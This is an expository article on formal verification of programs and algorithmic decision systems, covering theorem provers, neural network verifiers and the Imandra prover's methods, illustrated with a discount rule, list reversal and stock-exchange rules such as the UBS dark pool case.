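# Formal verification of machine learning and algorithmic decision systems: theorem proving, neural network verifiers and Imandra

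## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as specified on every input. The idea dates from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare began attaching logical assertions to programs and proving them (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*). Much of its early momentum in industry came from Intel's 1994 release of a Pentium processor with a faulty division instruction, which led to a recall costing the company nearly $500 million. Its competitor AMD then hired specialists to prove the division design of its next chip correct before manufacture (Ignatovich and Passmore, 2015, *Creating Safe and Fair Markets*).

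Ignatovich and Passmore were writing as founders of a company that wanted to sell the same methods to banks and exchanges. Their product, Imandra, is a theorem prover (a program that builds or checks proofs of general statements) designed for financial algorithms. Its users write in the Imandra Modelling Language (IML), a side-effect-free subset of the programming language OCaml, so a computer can run the same code that Imandra analyzes.

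### A discount rule, tested and proved

A shop's discount rule serves as a small example for Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Imandra CodeLogician*. In plain words it runs:

```
premium customer:    20 if the amount is over 100, otherwise 10
standard customer:   10 if the amount is over 100, otherwise 0
```

Suppose the shop wants to be sure that a customer who spends more never gets a smaller discount. A tester would try some pairs of orders, such as 50 and 150 or 100 and 101, and find nothing wrong. But if the amount is a 32-bit integer, there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly six centuries.

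The proof considers any two amounts a and b for the same customer, with a smaller than b. If a is over 100, then so is b, and both orders get the same discount. If a is 100 or less, it gets the lower of that customer's two rates, and b cannot get a lower one. These two cases cover every such pair of whole numbers, including numbers too large for any computer to store.

Most results in this field have the same shape:

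**for all inputs x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))**

Here f is the program, P is a condition on the input x (the precondition), and Q is the condition the output must satisfy. Q may also depend on x, which may be a pair of orders. A verification goal is one such statement, which a tool must prove for all inputs or refute.

The theorem covers only inputs that satisfy P. Whole numbers can be negative, and under the discount rule a premium customer with an order of −50, perhaps a refund, gets a discount of 10. If the person stating the goal sets P to "the amount is at least 0", the theorem does not cover refunds, and it remains true whatever the program does with them. If P is mistakenly written so that no input satisfies it, such as "over 100 and under 50", then every Q is provable and the proof is worthless.

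Some preconditions concern the program's environment and are easy to forget. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) lists several: there is enough memory, nothing else changes the variables while the program runs, the compiler worked correctly, and an outside vendor has not changed the format of its responses. Any of these can stop being true long after the proof is finished.

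### The system, the model and the specification

A formal proof about a program shows that a formal model of a system satisfies a specification. The system is what runs, here the shop's server with its code and database. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system, and the specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what the system must or must not do. The proof applies to the system only to the extent that the model matches it. Faithfulness is how closely the model matches the system, and also how closely the specification matches the intention behind it.

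A program's formal model can differ from the running system in how it represents integers. De Moura and Bjørner give the example of binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The program adds two positions, `low` and `high`, to find the middle. This is safe with ideal integers, which have no maximum size. But in languages such as Java and C, an `int` has a fixed width, commonly 32 bits. If both positions are 2³⁰, the sum comes out as −2³¹ and the program looks for an item at a negative position. A correct proof about ideal integers does not rule out this error.

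The discount rule could go wrong in the same way. Lin and colleagues have a language model translate ordinary code into IML, and they count the translation as correct if the same inputs give the same observable outputs. To help people judge this, Imandra divides the possible orders into four regions, one for each way the rule can behave, and generates a test from each. For standard customers, the tests are an order of 0, which should get no discount, and an order of 101, which should get a discount of 10. These tests are useful, but a shop whose real code had the threshold at 50 would pass both of them, and every theorem about the threshold of 100 would be false of that shop.

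When code calls an outside library, the model may contain only a placeholder for it, with axioms about how the library behaves. Lin and colleagues state that results then hold only under those axioms.

Specifications, by contrast, usually fail because they are too weak. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that it meets this specification, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. Forbidding the answer 1 would still allow −1 and −14. A real collection of verified programs that pad text to a given width had a similar problem. As Computer Things explains, the proofs concern the length of the text as the program counts it. For some Unicode characters that count differs from the width a reader sees on the screen, so the output was misaligned even though the proofs were valid.

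Smith's larger complaint was about the word "correct". On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles after its radar detected the rising moon. Nobody had verified the software, but Smith saw no reason to think that verification would have helped, because the designers had not considered the moon and would have left it out of the specification too. On this view, a proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions are compatible, and Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency". That description is accurate, and later technology has not changed it. The criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because most everyday bugs are mismatches between two descriptions, and Smith grants that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers mistakes.

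### What each verdict permits a user to conclude

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. It is complete for a class of problems if, given enough time, it settles every problem in that class. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer describes the same properties in terms of errors, so that a sound analysis misses none and a complete one raises no false alarms. He adds that both properties depend on what the analysis is looking for. A tool that wrongly labels code as unreachable raises a false alarm if its job is to criticise style, but it is unsound if a compiler will delete that code.

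Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that never reports "proved" is sound. The discount rule is the easiest example for seeing what a user can do with a verdict.

Suppose the verifier proves the goal that no discount exceeds 20. If the verifier is sound, then in the model no order of any size, from either kind of customer, gets a discount of more than 20. Whether the same is true of the shop's server depends on how faithfully the model represents the server.

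A verifier *refutes* a goal by finding a counterexample, a concrete input on which the goal is false. If the goal is that the discount never exceeds the amount of the order, one counterexample is a premium customer with an order of 5 who gets a discount of 10. This verdict requires little trust in the tool, because anyone can run the program on that order and check the result. The counterexample doesn't show whether the program or the goal is wrong. If 10 means ten dollars, the program is wrong, because the shop would be paying the customer to take the goods. If it means ten percent, the program is fine and the goal is wrong, because it compares a percentage with a sum of money. Lin and colleagues report that counterexamples in practice often expose a missing precondition or an error in the specification.

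A verdict of *unknown* means that the tool stopped without finding a proof or a counterexample. *Unrolling*, a page of Imandra's documentation, gives the example of a function that counts down from a whole number to zero and then returns 1, whatever number it starts from. Imandra's default method follows such a function for at most 100 steps, so it proves the claim for starting numbers below 99 but gives up on starting numbers below 100, even though the claim is still true. After such a verdict, the user can say that no counterexample exists within the depth the tool explored, which can be useful to know but is much weaker than a proof.

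If the verifier times out, the user learns something about the tool and the computer but nothing about the program. More time or a different solver might produce either a proof or a counterexample.

Given enough time and memory, Imandra should never return either of the last two verdicts for the discount rule. The rule has no loops or recursion and only compares whole numbers with constants, and Imandra's documentation describes its method as complete for goals of that kind.

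### The main families of tools

SMT solvers decide whether a formula over numbers, data types and the like can be made true. To prove a goal, a user asks the solver to find a violation, such as an order with a discount above 20. SAT means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that none does. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate the mechanism with a small formula which requires that a < 3 and that either a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5. The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as symbols that can be true or false. Its logical part finds an assignment that makes "a ≥ 3" false and "a ≥ 5" true. Its arithmetic part then detects that no number is both less than 3 and at least 5, and adds the missing rule that a ≥ 5 implies a ≥ 3. No assignment satisfies the formula together with this rule, so the solver returns UNSAT. On industrial problems, the solver repeats this exchange a great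 many times.

Model checkers suit systems that run indefinitely, such as a communication protocol or a robot's controller. The model is a set of states and the possible steps between them, and the specification is often written in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The checker explores every possible execution and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). If a program has too many states, it must first be reduced to a smaller model. In one of De Moura and Bjørner's examples, a single true-or-false variable replaces two counters that can grow without limit. The variable records whether the counters are equal, which is all the property depends on.

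Abstract interpretation runs the program on approximations, such as ranges, instead of exact values. For the discount rule, it finds that premium discounts lie between 10 and 20 and standard ones between 0 and 10, which proves that nobody gets more than 20. However, the approximation loses detail. On any given amount, a premium customer gets exactly 10 more than a standard one, but subtracting one range from the other shows only that the difference is between 0 and 20. An analysis that keeps only the ranges is still sound, but it raises a false alarm because it cannot prove that premium customers always get a larger discount.

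Automated theorem provers such as ACL2 need induction to prove properties of data of unlimited size. Ignatovich and Passmore illustrate this with sorting. A sorting program is correct if its output is always in order and is always a rearrangement of its input. To establish each property for all lists, one proves that it holds for the simplest list and that, if it holds for some list, it still holds after adding one more item at the front. The prover searches for such proofs automatically, though on hard goals the user usually has to supply intermediate lemmas.

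In interactive proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, the user directs the proof and the software checks every step. These systems can express nearly any mathematical statement and offer the least automation by default. Most have a command that accepts a statement without proof as a stopgap, and Computer Things warns against leaving one in. Bugs in the checker also occur, but much more rarely than the other ways verified code fails.

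Imandra combines ideas from several of these families. In *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)*, Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020) place it between SMT solvers, provers like ACL2 and interactive assistants. They advise looking for counterexamples before attempting induction, because first drafts of models and goals usually contain mistakes.

### Why no tool can settle every question

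No tool can determine, for every program, whether it ever grants a discount above 20. If such a tool existed, it could also determine whether any program p finishes on any input i. The tool would be applied to a new program that runs p on i, discards the result, and then grants a discount of 25. This new program breaks the limit exactly when p finishes on i. The tool would therefore provide a general test of whether programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such test exists. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

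Undecidability limits general methods, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Meyer points out that tools can still give correct answers about very large classes of programs, especially with hints from the programmer. Designers usually keep their tools sound and accept some false alarms or "unknown" verdicts. They cannot accept many, because people soon ignore a tool that often raises false alarms. Some designers also leave out language features that are hard to analyze, so their tools are sound only for programs that don't use those features.

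Another approach is to restrict the language. Imandra admits a function only after a proof that it always finishes, as Passmore and colleagues explain. This requirement keeps the logic consistent and gives the prover a basis for induction, but no general method can decide every claim about all inputs, even for programs that always finish.

### Rules people wrote and weights a machine learned

The discount rule is hand-written decision logic. Anyone can read it, ask the sales manager what the 100 is for, and turn the answer into a specification. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and the most common kind today is the neural network. A neural network can be read only to some extent, despite the common complaint that nobody can read one at all.

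Many networks are built from sums and the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The discount rule fits that form exactly. Let p be 1 for a premium customer and 0 for a standard one. On whole-number amounts,

discount = 10p + 10·ReLU(amount − 100) − 10·ReLU(amount − 101)

At an amount of 100, both ReLU terms are zero. From 101 upwards they differ by exactly 1, which adds the extra 10. This is a small neural network with every weight visible, and the schema "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" applies to it as it does to the original.

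Now suppose the shop had trained the network on last year's invoices, and the thresholds had come out at 103.4 and 104.1. The numbers are as easy to read as before, but nobody can tell from the network whether 103.4 is a mistake. No manager chose it, and the invoices are the only evidence of what it was supposed to be. Real networks have millions or billions of such numbers, and Manganaris and colleagues list the consequences for robots that run on them: poor interpretability, poor performance in situations unlike the training data, and vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs.

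Proofs about large networks take a lot of computation, which specialised verifiers are designed to handle. A separate problem, which faster computers do not solve, is that the specification may be missing. People can write down "no discount above 20" for a network as easily as for a rule, but nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the camera images containing a pedestrian. If one existed, there would be little need to train a network to recognise them. People who verify such networks therefore prove statements they can write down, for example that changing each pixel of a given image very slightly will not change the network's answer.

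## How Imandra finds proofs and counterexamples

Imandra has two main methods. Unrolling expands a program's function calls a few at a time while an SMT solver searches for a counterexample. The waterfall, an automated form of induction, searches for a proof that covers inputs of any size. Both methods rely on IML's requirement that every function finish on every input.

### Programs as equations

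A function definition in IML is both a program and an equation that the prover can use. Imandra's *Proving Program Termination* shows the danger with the definition f(x) = f(x) + 1. This function never returns a value, and subtracting f(x) from both sides of the equation gives 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved. Imandra therefore rejects the definition. It also rejects a more ordinary mistake, a function that adds up the whole numbers from x down to 0 and stops only when x equals 0. The function returns 15 for x = 5, but counts down forever from −1. Imandra accepts the function if the programmer changes the test to "x is 0 or less".

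To accept a recursive function, Imandra needs a measure, a quantity that gets smaller at every recursive call and cannot go on getting smaller forever. It can often find one automatically. Passmore and colleagues give an example in which the user supplies the measure, a function that pads a list on the left until it has n items:

```
left_pad(c, n, xs):
    if xs already has n items or more, return xs
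    otherwise, put c at the front of xs and call left_pad again
```

The list grows at each call, so the measure can be the number of items still missing, n minus the length of xs, but not the length itself. Padding [7] to three items with zeros takes the list from [7] to [0; 7] to [0; 0; 7], and the measure falls from 2 to 1 to 0.

The Ackermann function needs a subtler measure. It takes two numbers, m and n, and each recursive call either lowers m or keeps m the same and lowers n. When m drops, n can increase. For example, computing the function at (2, 3) leads to a call at (1, 7). The measure is m·ω + n, where ω is an infinite ordinal, a number larger than every whole number, so lowering m by one outweighs any increase in n. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so the recursion must terminate.

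The termination proof is useful again later. As Imandra's *Induction* explains, the prover turns a function's pattern of calls into an induction scheme, and the measure is what makes the scheme valid. Suppose the goal is that `left_pad` always returns at least n items. The scheme splits this into two tasks:

- Prove the claim for every list that already has n items. The function returns such a list unchanged, so the claim holds.
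- Prove the claim for a shorter list, assuming that it holds for the same list with one more c at the front. The function returns the same result for both lists, so the claim holds again.

Each assumption is about a longer list, whereas induction on lists usually assumes the claim for a shorter one. The induction is still valid because the measure falls at every call, so the chain of assumptions always reaches a list that needs no padding.

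A goal with several recursive functions may have several plausible induction schemes, and choosing the right one is often the key step in a hard proof. Imandra uses heuristics to choose. A user who wants a different scheme can write a function whose recursive calls follow the desired pattern, and Imandra will use that pattern regardless of what the function computes.

### Unrolling

An SMT solver cannot simply replace every recursive call with its definition, because the definition contains another call. Unrolling replaces calls one at a time, and the solver's own answers determine which call comes next. The algorithm in Passmore and colleagues runs as follows:

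1. Negate the goal, so that the solver (usually Z3) searches for a counterexample.
2. Treat the result of every recursive call as unknown, and add the assumption that the counterexample uses none of these calls.
3. Run the solver. If it finds a counterexample, stop, because the goal is false.
4. If it finds none, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of assumptions that was enough to rule a counterexample out. If the core is empty, stop, because the goal is true.
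5. Otherwise, pick a call from the core and replace it with its definition. Add the same assumption for any new calls in that definition, and go back to step 3.

Imandra's documentation gives the example of a countdown function, f(x), which returns 1 if x is 0 or less and otherwise returns f(x − 1). Suppose the goal is to prove that f(x) = 1 for every whole number x below 3.

| Calls expanded so far | Values of x the solver can use | Unsatisfiable core |
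|---|---|---|
| none | none | f(x) |
| f(x) | 0 and below | f(x − 1) |
| f(x), f(x − 1) | 1 and below | f(x − 2) |
| f(x), f(x − 1), f(x − 2) | 2 and below | empty |

In the last row, the solver can use every number below 3 and still finds no counterexample. This result no longer depends on any assumption about unexpanded calls, so the core is empty and the goal is a theorem. Similarly, a goal about numbers below 100 takes 100 expansions, so it reaches Imandra's default limit.

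A counterexample found this way is genuine because it does not depend on any call whose value is still unknown. An empty core proves the goal for all inputs, because expanding more calls could not produce a counterexample. If Imandra reaches the step limit first, the verdict is unknown.

Passmore and colleagues require the choice in step 5 to be fair, so the algorithm must eventually expand every call. According to Imandra's documentation, this makes unrolling "complete for counterexamples" on a wide class of problems, meaning that if a counterexample exists, the search will in principle reach it, though not necessarily soon. Imandra did not originate the approach. Blanc, Kneuss and colleagues use a similar strategy with the same guarantee in Leon, a verifier for Scala programs.

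### Reversing a list

Passmore and colleagues reproduce a session that starts with `rev`, a function that reverses a list. The user enters the false claim that `rev(x)` is never `[5; 6; 7]`. After 10 steps and 0.026 seconds, Imandra returns the counterexample `x = [7; 6; 5]`.

The number of steps makes sense given the usual definition of `rev`, which reverses everything after the first item and then joins the first item to the end. For a list of three items, this takes four calls to `rev` and six to the joining function, ten in all.

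The user then runs `rev` on the counterexample and gets [5; 6; 7]. Imandra's developers emphasize that users can execute a counterexample immediately. This saves little effort with a list of three numbers, but a counterexample for a trading system can be a long series of orders, and running it through the model shows where the behaviour went wrong.

A solution can even include a function. In the same session, the user asks for a function f and a list of five numbers that satisfy a condition. Starting from 0, one applies f to the running total, adds the next number in the list, and repeats. The total must end at 100. Imandra finds the list [571; 8855; 7149; 8098; −6183] and a function that the following table defines completely:

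| Input | 609 | 11292 | 8945 | 13951 | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2437 | 1796 | 5853 | 6283 | 38 |

The calculation starts with f(0) = 38, and 38 + 571 = 609. Next, f(609) = 2437, and 2437 + 8855 = 11292. The last step is 6283 − 6183 = 100.

The next example is a true claim, rev(rev(x)) = x, which means that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. With a limit of 25 steps, Imandra reports that it has proved the claim "up to 25 steps". This is a bounded proof, and the bound counts function calls, not items in the list. Reversing a three-item list twice takes 20 calls and a four-item list takes 30, so the result covers only lists of at most three items.

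Adding the bound as a precondition turns a bounded result into an ordinary theorem, such as "for every list of at most three items, reversing it twice returns the original list". According to Imandra's documentation, the tool can do this conversion automatically. The theorem covers only inputs within the bound, so it would also hold for a program that fails only on lists of ten items.

To cover lists of every length, the user switches to induction. Imandra proves this claim without further help, but it cannot always do so. *CheckINN* (2022), which describes a neural network library for Imandra, includes a lemma about extreme values in a list of numbers. Imandra could prove the lemma for any fixed length by unrolling, but could not prove it automatically for lists of arbitrary length.

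### The waterfall

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began writing a program to find proofs by induction in Edinburgh in 1972. Within about a year they had most of the steps that Imandra still uses, arranged in what became known as the waterfall. ACL2 descends from their program. Imandra adapts their method to a typed language whose functions can take other functions as inputs.

Imandra's *Waterfall* describes the steps in order. A goal starts at the first step and moves through the rest until one of them changes it. The result, which may be several smaller goals, goes into a pool, and each goal in the pool starts again from the first step. When the pool is empty, the original goal is a theorem.

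- **Simplification** rewrites the goal using definitions, arithmetic and lemmas that Imandra has already proved. This step finishes off most goals.
- **An unrolling check** looks briefly for a counterexample. Occasionally it proves the goal instead.
- **Destructor elimination** replaces expressions such as "the first item of x" and "the rest of x" with plain variables a and b, and replaces x itself with the list made from a and b.
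- **Fertilization** uses an equation among the assumptions to replace one expression with another in the conclusion, then discards the equation.
- **Generalization** replaces a repeated expression with a new variable, which makes the goal stronger and sometimes easier to prove by induction.
- **Induction** chooses a scheme and produces new goals for the pool.

The proof that rev(rev(x)) = x shows why it can help to prove a stronger goal than the one required. If h :: t is the list with first item h and remaining items t, and @ joins two lists, then rev(h :: t) is rev(t) @ [h].

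Neither simplification nor the other early steps can settle the claim, so Imandra tries induction. The empty list is easy. For a list h :: t, Imandra may assume that rev(rev(t)) = t, and after simplification it has to prove

rev(rev(t) @ [h]) = h :: t

Fertilization uses the assumption in reverse, replacing t on the right with rev(rev(t)):

rev(rev(t) @ [h]) = h :: rev(rev(t))

Now rev(t) occurs on both sides. Generalization replaces it with a new variable g, which can be any list:

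rev(g @ [h]) = h :: rev(g)

This means that if h is at the end of a list, reversing the list puts h at the front. It was not part of the original claim, and a human prover would probably have stated it as a separate lemma. A second induction, this time on g, proves it. If g starts with an item k and continues with u, both sides simplify to h :: (rev(u) @ [k]).

Generalization can turn a true goal into a false one. For example, if Imandra replaces the square of x with a variable v, the new goal omits the fact that v cannot be negative. Imandra therefore uses unrolling to test each proposed generalization and drops any for which it finds a counterexample. The user can also supply a rule that squares are at least 0, and Imandra will then attach that condition to v.

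If a goal passes through every step unchanged, Imandra stops, shows the user where it got stuck and suggests lemmas. The user then has to find a lemma that lets the proof continue. For example, once Imandra has proved the claim about reversing a list twice, the user can tell the simplifier to replace rev(rev(x)) with x wherever it appears. Passmore and colleagues hope that with a good set of such rules, simplification alone will prove most useful theorems in a subject, leaving induction as a last resort. The waterfall is automated, but on hard problems much still depends on the user's choice of lemmas.

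A stuck proof looks much the same whether the goal is false or a lemma is missing, so someone who starts with induction can spend a day looking for a lemma that does not exist. Passmore and colleagues advise searching for counterexamples first, which makes this less likely.

Some true goals suit neither method. *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya, 2022) reports that the waterfall never finished on certain claims about particular networks. Proving these claims takes a lot of arithmetic and no induction.

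### Region decomposition

Users often want to know what a program does before they have a goal to prove. Region decomposition helps by dividing a function's inputs into regions. Each region has constraints that define which inputs belong to it, an expression for the function's output on those inputs, and usually a sample input. The documentation calls the output expression the region's invariant, though it need not be a constant. In a region where the function adds 1 to its input x, for example, the invariant is x + 1.

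Imandra's documentation defines the aim exactly. If the constraints are C₀, C₁, …, Cₘ and the corresponding outputs are R₀, R₁, …, Rₘ, the original function must be equivalent to

if C₀ then R₀, else if C₁ then R₁, … else Rₘ

A plain decomposition normally covers every input, and no input falls into two regions. For the discount rule, the result is small enough to print in full:

| Customer | Amount | Discount |
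|---|---|---|
| premium | 101 or more | 20 |
| premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| standard | 100 or less | 0 |

A sales manager could check this table without knowing any logic. Imandra can also merge regions that have the same output. Here that leaves three regions, because premium customers with small orders and standard customers with large orders both get 10.

A side condition restricts the decomposition to the inputs relevant to a particular question. It can also improve the tests. The tests that Lin and colleagues generate for standard customers, orders of 0 and 101, would miss code that wrongly checked for "100 or more" instead of "more than 100". Adding the side condition that the amount is at least 100 shrinks one of the regions for standard customers to the single amount 100, so the test for that region has to use 100.

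A basis is a list of functions that Imandra should leave unexpanded. Suppose the shop decides who counts as a premium customer from ten years of purchases, using a function with hundreds of branches. If that function is in the basis, the regions contain the condition "the function returns premium" and the table keeps its four rows, but the table no longer shows how a customer becomes premium.

These controls are necessary because each independent yes-or-no condition doubles the number of regions. Two conditions give four regions. If the shop adds a holiday sale that applies to everyone, there are eight, and twenty conditions give 1,048,576. A table of that size is too long to read, and generating a test for each row may also be impractical. Recursive functions are harder still, because each additional item in a list can add new paths through the program. Imandra's interface includes settings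 that stop the process early in such cases, but a user who relies on them should not describe the result as complete.

The number of regions can also make a program look more complicated than it is. Imandra's *Region Decomposition* gives the example of a function with a branch for positive numbers whose square is negative. The first result lists three regions, one of which contains no numbers. Imandra can prune impossible regions, but it must prove that their constraints contradict each other, which is difficult if the arithmetic is difficult.

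Even a complete decomposition describes only the formal model, so if the IML version of the discount rule omits a special case for staff purchases, the table will omit it too.

### What ImandraX changes

ImandraX, the current version of the prover, keeps the language, unrolling, the waterfall and region decomposition. Most of its changes affect how people work with them. Imandra's documentation lists a plugin for the VS Code editor, a command-line program that can check a whole file each time a team changes its code, and an interface that lets Python programs send goals and receive results. ImandraX also stores finished proofs and repeats one only when something it depends on has changed.

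The largest addition for expert users is a language of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The simplest tactic, `auto`, runs the waterfall. Others do one small thing, such as expanding a single definition or splitting the proof into cases. In an example from Imandra's *Tactics*, the user proves that the absolute value of x is never negative by splitting the goal into x ≥ 0 and x < 0 and applying `auto` to each part. In the older version, users guided proofs with a smaller, less systematic set of annotations.

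ImandraX also proves all the lemmas in a file in parallel, assuming for each one that the earlier lemmas are true. The older version worked through them in order and stopped at the first failure. Users can now work on the main theorem before finishing its supporting lemmas, but a "proved" next to the theorem doesn't establish it until everything above it has succeeded. Later proofs likewise depend on termination checks. If a function fails its check, ImandraX may still attempt later proofs as though the check had passed, and may run until it times out.

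ImandraX is missing some features. The older Imandra could pass a counterexample directly to any OCaml program running alongside it. ImandraX requires a conversion through the programming interface, though users can still evaluate counterexamples inside the tool. It also does not yet let users limit unrolling by data size, for instance to lists of up to ten items.

### Comparison with other provers

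Imandra is most similar to ACL2, whose logic is also a programming language, a subset of Lisp. ACL2 has no static types and does not let programs pass functions to other functions. Imandra supports both, but it must translate a goal and everything the goal depends on into simpler definitions that an SMT solver can handle before it attempts the goal, so IML excludes programs for which this translation would fail. Passmore and colleagues give the example of a function that applies any given function to each item of a list. If the goal is about adding 1 to each item, Imandra creates a version of the function that only does that.

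A plain SMT solver is the better choice for a goal without recursion, since Imandra will pass most of the work to one anyway. But with recursive definitions, a plain solver may never finish, even on a claim as simple as rev(rev(x)) = x, because standard SMT logic has no induction.

Lean can express much more than Imandra. Its types can depend on values, so a programmer can define the type of matrices with 3 rows and 4 columns, and Lean will reject a program that multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes. IML has no such types, so when Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya represented matrices as lists of lists, they had to write explicit size checks, which cluttered the code. They also could not store a function inside a data structure, because IML forbids it. Statements of the form "for every x there is a y" are also awkward in Imandra, since the user must write a function that computes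 the y.

These limits matter most in pure mathematics. *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a web page that tracks how many of 100 well-known theorems each system has proved, lists 95 for Isabelle, 83 for Lean, 48 for ACL2 and 20 for Imandra. The page describes the list as rather arbitrary. The counts probably reflect how many mathematicians use each system as much as what its logic can express, so they are of little help to a bank choosing a tool.

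In return, Imandra offers automation and counterexamples, though its lead in both is less clear than it was in 2020. Lean now has a tactic, `grind`, that handles case analysis and linear arithmetic automatically. Formal, a property checker that runs on Lean, also looks for counterexamples. For the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, it finds the counterexample [0, 1]. It uses a library that tries random inputs, which works well when a claim is false for most lists. Random inputs would be much less likely to produce [7; 6; 5], which Imandra's unrolling finds by working from the definition.

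### What a user has to trust

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it, but a verdict of "proved" depends on Imandra's translation of the goal, its simplifier, its induction schemes and often an external SMT solver. A bug in any of them could produce a false theorem. To guard against such bugs in the SMT solver Z3, Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda*, work on checking its proofs with other provers, with railway control systems in mind.

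Some proof assistants reduce this risk with a small kernel. Their automated methods can be arbitrarily complicated, but each must expand into elementary steps, and a short program checks every step. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, Isabelle, HOL and Coq are among the systems with this design and ACL2 is not, and the design makes the implementation more complicated and sometimes makes proofs slower. Lean also uses a kernel, which matters more now that AI systems write many proofs. In Harmonic's commercial service *Aristotle*, an AI system writes proofs about code and Lean checks every step, so the result does not depend on the AI being right.

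Imandra's maker advertises "independently auditable output", and ImandraX returns a printed proof with its verdict. The proof helps an auditor follow the argument, but it is a weaker safeguard than an open kernel that anyone can inspect and rerun. Imandra's public repository for ImandraX contains the programming interface and an installation script, but the prover itself is distributed as a compiled program. Lean is open source, so a sceptical user can read its checker or write another one.

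For polynomial inequalities, Imandra's users already have a way around this problem. *ACL2 Proofs of Nonlinear Inequalities with Imandra* (2023) presents an interface that turns Imandra's proofs of these inequalities into proofs that ACL2 can check. One example is the theorem that if ax² + bx + c = 0 has a solution, then b² − 4ac is not negative. A proof takes some searching to find but is easy to check. Whenever ax² + bx + c = 0, multiplying out shows that b² − 4ac equals (2ax + b)², and a square is never negative. ACL2 checks this kind of argument over the rational numbers, so a user who trusts ACL2's check does not have to trust Imandra.

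## Verifying trading systems and other hand-written decision logic

Stock exchanges are a natural place to apply these methods because their rules are hand-written and public, and regulators can fine an exchange for breaking them. Much of the specification therefore exists before verification begins, although it is in English.

Imandra's founders, Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, were college roommates in Texas who both later moved to Britain. Their *Mathematically Verifying Algorithms* traces the company to a time when software failures had hit the exchange operator BATS and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost about $400 million. Passmore was then researching the safety of autopilot software at Cambridge, and Ignatovich was running a trading desk at Deutsche Bank. They concluded that finance had the same problem as aviation and founded Aesthetic Integration, which later took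 the name of its product. In December 2015 the company won a competition run by the bank UBS with an entry that included an analysis of UBS's own trading venue, for which the bank had just paid a record penalty. *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning* (Basar, 2015) reported that the company was working with several large financial institutions.

### The UBS dark pool

A trading venue keeps an order book, a sorted list of the buy and sell orders waiting to trade. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, a market order trades at any available price, and a pegged order's price follows the current market price. Venues usually sort orders by price-time priority, which puts the best price first and breaks ties in favor of the earlier order. A dark pool is a private venue that does not display its orders, so its customers rely heavily on the operator's description of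 the rules.

US rules generally forbid venues to accept orders priced in fractions of a cent. Otherwise, a trader could bid $10.0001 and move ahead of someone already waiting to buy at $10.00, for an extra cent per hundred shares. According to the SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, UBS's dark pool had an order type called PrimaryPegPlus that allowed this. UBS had pitched it almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency trading firms and had not told all its other customers about it. A UBS subsidiary paid more than $14.4 million to settle this and other charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

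Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, express the rule as a verification goal. In words, it runs:

**for every starting state of the venue and every sequence of messages, once the venue has processed the messages and traded all eligible orders, no order left in the book has a price in fractions of a cent**

For brevity, they leave out an exception for stocks trading below $1.00. The goal is also slightly weaker than the rule, because the rule forbids the venue to *accept* such an order, while the goal applies only to the final state of the book. An order at $10.0001 that trades at once and leaves the book would break the rule without violating the goal.

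The case study does not report a proof of this goal, and a proof would not have settled the SEC's case, which concerned the venue as it operated from 2008 to 2012. The model, about 800 lines of IML, follows a description that UBS filed with the SEC in June 2015. The SEC had found UBS's earlier filings inconsistent and incomplete about these orders. If a filing omits an order type, a model built from it will too, and the goal could be proved for the model even if the real venue violates it. To check the real system, Ignatovich and Passmore propose running tests generated from the model against that system and replaying its historical data through the model.

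The SEC's other main complaint was that orders placed through UBS's own algorithms could avoid trading with market makers and high-frequency firms, and that UBS did not disclose this to all customers for about 30 months. The rule is that only disclosed restrictions may stop two compatible orders from trading. Ignatovich and Passmore formalize this by requiring that any two states of the venue with the same best orders and the same disclosed restrictions either both produce a trade or both produce none. If an undisclosed factor could block a trade, some pair of these states would differ in that factor and in the outcome.

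Comparing two runs can also show whether a venue favours particular clients. A dark pool needs to know who sent each order, and it is hard to tell from trading records alone whether that knowledge affects the price, as Imandra's *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* notes. The records show what happened when client A sent an order, but not what would have happened if client B had sent it. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects* (Passmore, 2017) describes such a check on the rules of the SIX Swiss Exchange. The goal was that two sets of orders differing only in client identity trade at the same price. Imandra found a counterexample to the first version, and the goal held after a revision. In Ignatovich and Passmore's earlier study of a simple exchange, a similar goal required the analysis of more than 400,000 separate regions of the venue's behaviour.

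### A ranking that goes in a circle

While modelling the UBS filing, Ignatovich and Passmore found a problem that the SEC had not raised. The ranking in their model was not transitive, meaning that A could outrank B and B could outrank C without A outranking C. Any ranking used to sort an order book must be transitive. Imandra detected the problem in less than two seconds.

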